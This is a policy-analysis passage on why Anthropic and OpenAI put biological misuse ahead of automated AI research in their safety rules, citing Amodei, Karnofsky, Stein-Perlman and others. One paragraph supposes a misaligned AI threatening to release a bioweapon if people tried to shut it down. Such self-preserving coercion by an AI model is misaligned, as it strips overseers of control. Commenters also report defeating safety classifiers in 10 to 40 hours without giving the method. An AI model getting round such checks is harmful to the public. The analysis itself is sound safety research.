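The fact that no thresholds were triggered is weak evidence by itself, since METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, and later models also fell well short of replacing Anthropic's staff. How the companies wrote and revised the rules is more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated research had a 0.2 chance of ending up with weaker requirements than biology if it had displaced misuse from the binding rules, and a 0.7 chance if it had not. Someone who was 50% confident that it had displaced misuse in this way should then drop to about 22% after seeing that its requirements were weaker.

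This argument applies only to binding rules, and automated research could still have taken up more of the companies' attention or money. Security measures are also hard to assign to one risk, because those that the companies justified by the risks of biological misuse and hacking protected the same model weights that someone could use to automate research.

The table compares the first time each company treated a model as crossing a threshold in each area.

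| Company and area | First model | Date | Protections required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Claude Opus 4, as a precaution | May 2025 | Misuse safeguards; ASL-3 security |
| Anthropic, hacking | No threshold; Claude Mythos Preview withheld by choice | April 2026 | None under the policy |
| Anthropic, automated research | None by August 2026 | – | None triggered; Risk Reports required in any case |
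| OpenAI, biology | ChatGPT agent, High as a precaution | July 2025 | Misuse safeguards; strong security |
| OpenAI, hacking | GPT-5.3-Codex, High as a precaution | February 2026 | Misuse safeguards; strong security; misalignment safeguards in dispute |
| OpenAI, hacking | GPT-6 Astra, Critical | September 2026 | Stronger safeguards against misuse and misalignment, including for internal use |
| OpenAI, automated research | None up to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 | – | None triggered; High would require strong security |

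## How insiders and critics explain the attention misuse received

Anthropic and OpenAI set firmer rules for biology than for automated AI research, but it is rarely possible to tell from a rule alone why a company adopted it. Some insiders and critics think biology came first because its misuse could do the most harm. Others think companies favoured misuse because they knew how to reduce it, or because they were under pressure from laws, bad publicity and customers. Most of the people who witnessed the decisions worked for the companies, so their interests affect how far their accounts can be trusted.

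### The argument from the scale of harm

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" among the ways that individuals and small groups could use AI to cause destruction. He reasoned that the ability to kill on a large scale and the wish to do so rarely occur together. A disturbed loner may want to kill people but lacks the skill and discipline of a virologist, who is unlikely to want to. A model that could guide an ordinary person through making a biological weapon over weeks or months would remove this protection.

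The argument holds even if few people want such an attack. Suppose that five million people could get this help, and that each had a one-in-100-million chance per year of using it successfully. The chance of at least one attack would be about 5% in one year and 22% over five years. If each person's chance were ten times lower, the five-year figure would fall to about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones.

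Amodei thought the best objection was that few people might ever want to use this ability. Violent people might avoid a weapon that could infect them and takes months to make. He would even bet against an attack as soon as one became widely possible. But he called this "very flimsy protection", since some terrorists have been willing to spend a long time on their plans. He also doubted that other barriers were enough. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, but US law did not require it. He cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

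OpenAI followed similar reasoning in 2025 when it refused to wait for a biological attack before choosing its safeguards. A company can learn from repeated hacking incidents, but the first successful biological attack could kill millions. Amodei also ranked hacking below biology because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them.

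Amodei's evidence about what models could already do is weaker. He wrote that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. But the best-known measurement from that time came from Anthropic's planning trial, and the large laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices.

Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, gave a historical reason to doubt the danger from novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific degrees, yet all of its attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995 failed. Sørensen blamed practical difficulties with living material, which a chatbot that answers questions well would not have solved. Amodei expects models to also help people find and fix mistakes as they work. The two disagree mainly about whether such coaching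 can replace hands-on experience.

Amodei would probably have called misuse a grave danger whatever Anthropic's real priorities were, so his statements alone are weak evidence of them. However, Fortune (2026) noted that he had been warning about AI-assisted weapons for years, so he is unlikely to have invented the concern to justify the classifiers. He also disclosed that the classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models and reduced the company's profit margins.

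Biosecurity researchers outside the companies make a similar argument, with less commercial interest in it. One is Richard Moulange, then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that some people in AI safety thought their colleagues talked about biological weapons only to win over governments, which already understood the threat. He agreed that this familiarity helped, but insisted that his own fear was genuine, and put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic at 1–2% for 2026 (Wiblin, 2026). Moulange's field gains influence when people take this risk seriously, but he also criticised how the companies had approached it.

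### The safeguards did not follow the ranking of harms

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that people should probably worry substantially more about governments and other powerful groups using AI to seize or keep power than about biological attacks by individuals. A filter on customers' questions offers little protection against a government that controls its own model, or against the leaders of an AI company. If concern alone had determined what Anthropic built, its most elaborate safeguards in 2025 should have addressed this danger.

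Amodei looked to the law for protection against seizures of power. His 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He may be as sincerely concerned about seizures of power as he is about biology, but an AI company can build a biology filter by itself.

Moulange suspected that convenience had also influenced the choice of attacker. He wondered whether the companies in the Frontier Model Forum had centred their biology thresholds on novices because novices worried them most or because they were the "easiest thing to measure". Undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit for trials. The companies argued that novices would benefit first because they had the most room to improve. Moulange expected people with some expertise to benefit more than novices, who may fail even with help,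 or top experts, who may not need it. He expected the same pattern as with AI coding tools, which help programmers more than people who have never written code.

According to Wiblin, Anthropic's own trials supported Moulange. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave people with PhD-level training little help, Opus 4 gave them meaningful help, and those using Opus 4.5 came close to the company's critical limit. Sørensen likewise thought that companies built guardrails against novices because misuse by novices was easy to measure and prevent. A trained attacker may ask only questions that thousands of legitimate scientists also ask.

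### Stein-Perlman's case that misuse was the easier problem

Stein-Perlman argued in August 2025 that companies should worry less about misuse through their own services than about misaligned models and theft by states. He thought that misuse in general was a fairly small danger compared with some others, and that a company has to prevent only the extra harm its service adds, since attackers can turn to models that are openly available, badly guarded or stolen. On preventing that harm, he believed that "we largely know how to do it", mainly with classifiers. He also expected everyone to notice that misuse was serious before it became catastrophic, and companies could then stop offering their models widely.

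He was much more pessimistic about theft. If another country could immediately steal an AI system that greatly sped up AI research, the developer could not put much effort into safety without risking being overtaken. Preventing such theft would require security level 5, the highest on RAND's scale. Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its models from states, and he did not think it was on track to do so in time. He found the companies' plans for misalignment so vague that a company could act unsafely and still claim to be following its plan.

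OpenAI and Amodei would most clearly reject his expectation of a warning. It has held up fairly well for hacking, where companies saw real attacks and restricted their strongest models in 2026. In biology, the first clear sign could be the catastrophe, and withdrawing a model afterwards would be too late. The British institute's success against GPT-5 also suggests that knowing roughly how to build a safeguard does not guarantee that it will work.

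Stein-Perlman argued about what companies should have put first, and had no inside knowledge of their reasons. He also had no obvious commercial reason to play down misuse. His ranking makes it plausible that companies did the easier work first, but a company could also have put misuse first because it disagreed with him about how bad a biological attack would be.

### Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic

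Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on the policy it adopted in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explained how the earlier policy had led the company to work so hard on jailbreaks.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very much like that policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Other staff had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, respond to customers who complained about false alarms, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure that partners selling Claude on other platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy with other work and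 had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Without a shared goal, Karnofsky would have expected only some teams to make an effort, which would have left the protections weak.

Karnofsky doubts that the old policy's influence came mainly from its apparent threat to halt development if Anthropic missed its targets. Everyone at the company knew that its leaders had publicly adopted the goal, so anyone who put it at risk met resistance, and the dispute could go to senior managers. Anthropic's public report on its safeguards added to this pressure. When staff considered changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

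Karnofsky concluded that such a policy works best when it sets an "ambitious but achievable" target. Jailbreak resistance met that standard, unlike the goals for the next level. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's products so much that the effect would be similar.

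The urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security step by step and hope the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the higher thresholds, because crossing one could have badly damaged the company. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

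Preparation for CBRN-4, one of the higher goals, which covers misuse for weapons, stalled along with preparation for AI R&D-5. This is some of the best evidence that feasibility mattered. If Anthropic had simply cared more about misuse than about automated research, work on CBRN-4 should have slowed less.

Karnofsky was also "pretty uncertain" that the jailbreak work had deserved all the energy and priority it received. He wrote that the harm it addressed, novices making chemical and biological weapons, was not in the "maximal-stakes category" he expected his readers to care about most. He did value the experience, which he thought could help Anthropic build stronger defences against misuse later. In a footnote, he conceded that the researchers might have done something better with their time, but he still thought the classifiers were a good project because they were useful and fairly quick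 to develop.

This testimony is more credible because senior staff rarely question the value of their employer's best-known safety achievement. To use invented numbers again, such an admission might have a 0.3 chance at a company where misuse was central and a 0.5 chance at one where it was merely convenient. The admission would then lower a 50% belief that misuse was central to about 38%. However, Karnofsky was defending a new policy built around achievable goals, so he had a reason to emphasise how well one had worked. He was also giving his own opinion of the stakes, and his chief executive had called biological attacks a "first-class risk" a month earlier.

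One commenter on his post disputed that the work had succeeded, estimating that about ten hours of effort could defeat any model's safeguards on a particular question, which would barely slow down someone seriously trying to build a weapon. Another replied that the estimate was based on an example involving a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's classifiers did not cover at the time. A third pointed out that monitoring could more easily catch an attacker who had to make many attempts. One of the people who had found the chemical example added that their team later got past the biology filters too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and that a patch followed their report. Judging by these figures, the goal seems to have been achievable partly because Anthropic had defined it modestly.

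### The case for outside pressure is thin

Hersman and Nelson (2026) are among the few named authors who directly credit outside pressure. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, they thought that "genuine concern and the risk of legal liability" had probably both driven the companies' commitments on weapons, but they gave no example of a lawsuit or a company decision that liability had influenced. A commenter on a safety forum similarly argued that serious misuse would threaten an AI company's commercial success, so even a company interested only in power should invest heavily in preventing it. This argument is plausible, especially if investigators could trace a disaster to one company's model, but it is not evidence of what happened in 2025.

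New laws cannot explain the first safeguards, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 four months before California passed Senate Bill 53. Anthropic may have expected regulation, but Karnofsky thinks legislators find it much easier to require practices that companies already follow, so the safeguards may have influenced the law more than the reverse. Anthropic also campaigned for regulation, and Amodei wrote that the company had helped pass the California law. He later called for mandatory outside testing of powerful models in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

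Some critics think Anthropic's real aim is regulation. After the company's November 2025 report on Chinese hacking, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack. The Decoder reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or trying to bend regulation to its own advantage. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open models. That motive might explain why Anthropic publicised its hacking cases so widely, but it doesn't explain the biology filters well, because a company can alarm legislators without paying to run classifiers on its own products.

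Customers mostly objected to the filters. Karnofsky lists their complaints about false alarms among the problems staff had to manage, and Sørensen reports that Anthropic's limits frustrated many people doing legitimate biology. Karnofsky thought jailbreak resistance was an odd goal for a business and credited the policy, not ordinary commercial incentives, with making it a priority. OpenAI predicted in its June 2025 announcement that safety and security would "pencil out for investors", but it was referring to new startups in AI and biosecurity.

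The evidence is stronger for reputational pressure than for the other kinds. Karnofsky expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own public standards, and criticism in the press may have prompted xAI to describe its biology filters. Fear of embarrassment can explain why Anthropic finished the work it had promised, but not why it chose to make such detailed promises about biology in 2023.

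### Concern and convenience together

Amodei's fear of a pandemic and Karnofsky's account of achievable goals are compatible, though the two men seem to disagree about how much the work mattered. A company can rank biological misuse high and then work on the part it knows how to reduce. It could have included biology in its policy because it feared a pandemic and kept the promises that were feasible, and its staff could have continued working on them because of the risk of embarrassment.

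The safeguards were narrow, which fits this combination. Hersman and Nelson complained that the field had fixed on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and paid far less attention to states, terrorist groups, chemical weapons and improvised explosives. Chemical weapons and explosives involve different technical steps from viruses, so testing whether a model helps with viruses doesn't show whether it helps with the others. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker had already argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the focus on CBRN weapons hid how armed forces were using AI for surveillance and choosing targets. In their view, a hypothetical form of misuse had drawn attention away from one that was already happening.

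Neither criticism proves that convenience drove the choice. A pandemic could kill far more people than an explosive, so a company concerned only with the scale of harm might also start with viruses. The focus on novices could also reflect concern about harm, because Amodei especially feared giving expert ability to people who had the motive but not the skill. The stalled work on CBRN-4 is stronger evidence of convenience, because the effort weakened even though the potential harm at that level was greater.

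### Whether misuse work drew effort from other safety work

None of these insiders said that automated AI research had taken resources from work on misuse. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and resigned in February 2026, came closest. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reports that his work had included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that his team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma was well placed to know about any cuts to misuse work, but neither report quotes him as describing one or blaming automated research, and he could just as well have meant commercial pressure.

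Several people worried instead that some safety work was drawing staff away from more important work. Stein-Perlman's ranking implies that each engineer working on biology filters could have done more good on misalignment or security against states. One forum essay complained more broadly that some safety researchers end up making products safer while believing they are working on existential risk. Karnofsky warned that rigid policies can take safety-minded staff away from what should be their top priorities, because those staff often do much of the compliance work.

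The commenter who had doubted the jailbreak defences thought the loss extended well beyond the companies. In this view, the safety community had spent years on promises to act once tests showed danger, and jobs at the organisations that design such tests became the most popular and prestigious. The commenter thought these people should have campaigned for immediate limits on AI development. But the same organisations also test for dangers from autonomous AI, so misuse explains only part of this diversion of effort.

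Work on misuse can also help protect against misaligned AI. Moulange pointed out that a misaligned AI system could use a biological weapon itself, or threaten to release one if people tried to shut it down. Vaccines and early detection would help against such a system as well as against a terrorist. A filter on customers' conversations would help much less, because it might not cover an AI system working inside the company.

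Karnofsky gave the most specific example of a possible drawback, in security. For ASL-3, Anthropic had concentrated on protecting model weights, particularly by limiting outbound data. He considered those limits a reasonable bet but worried that the company had underinvested in many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks. Attention to misuse was not the only possible cause, since AI R&D-4 required the same security.
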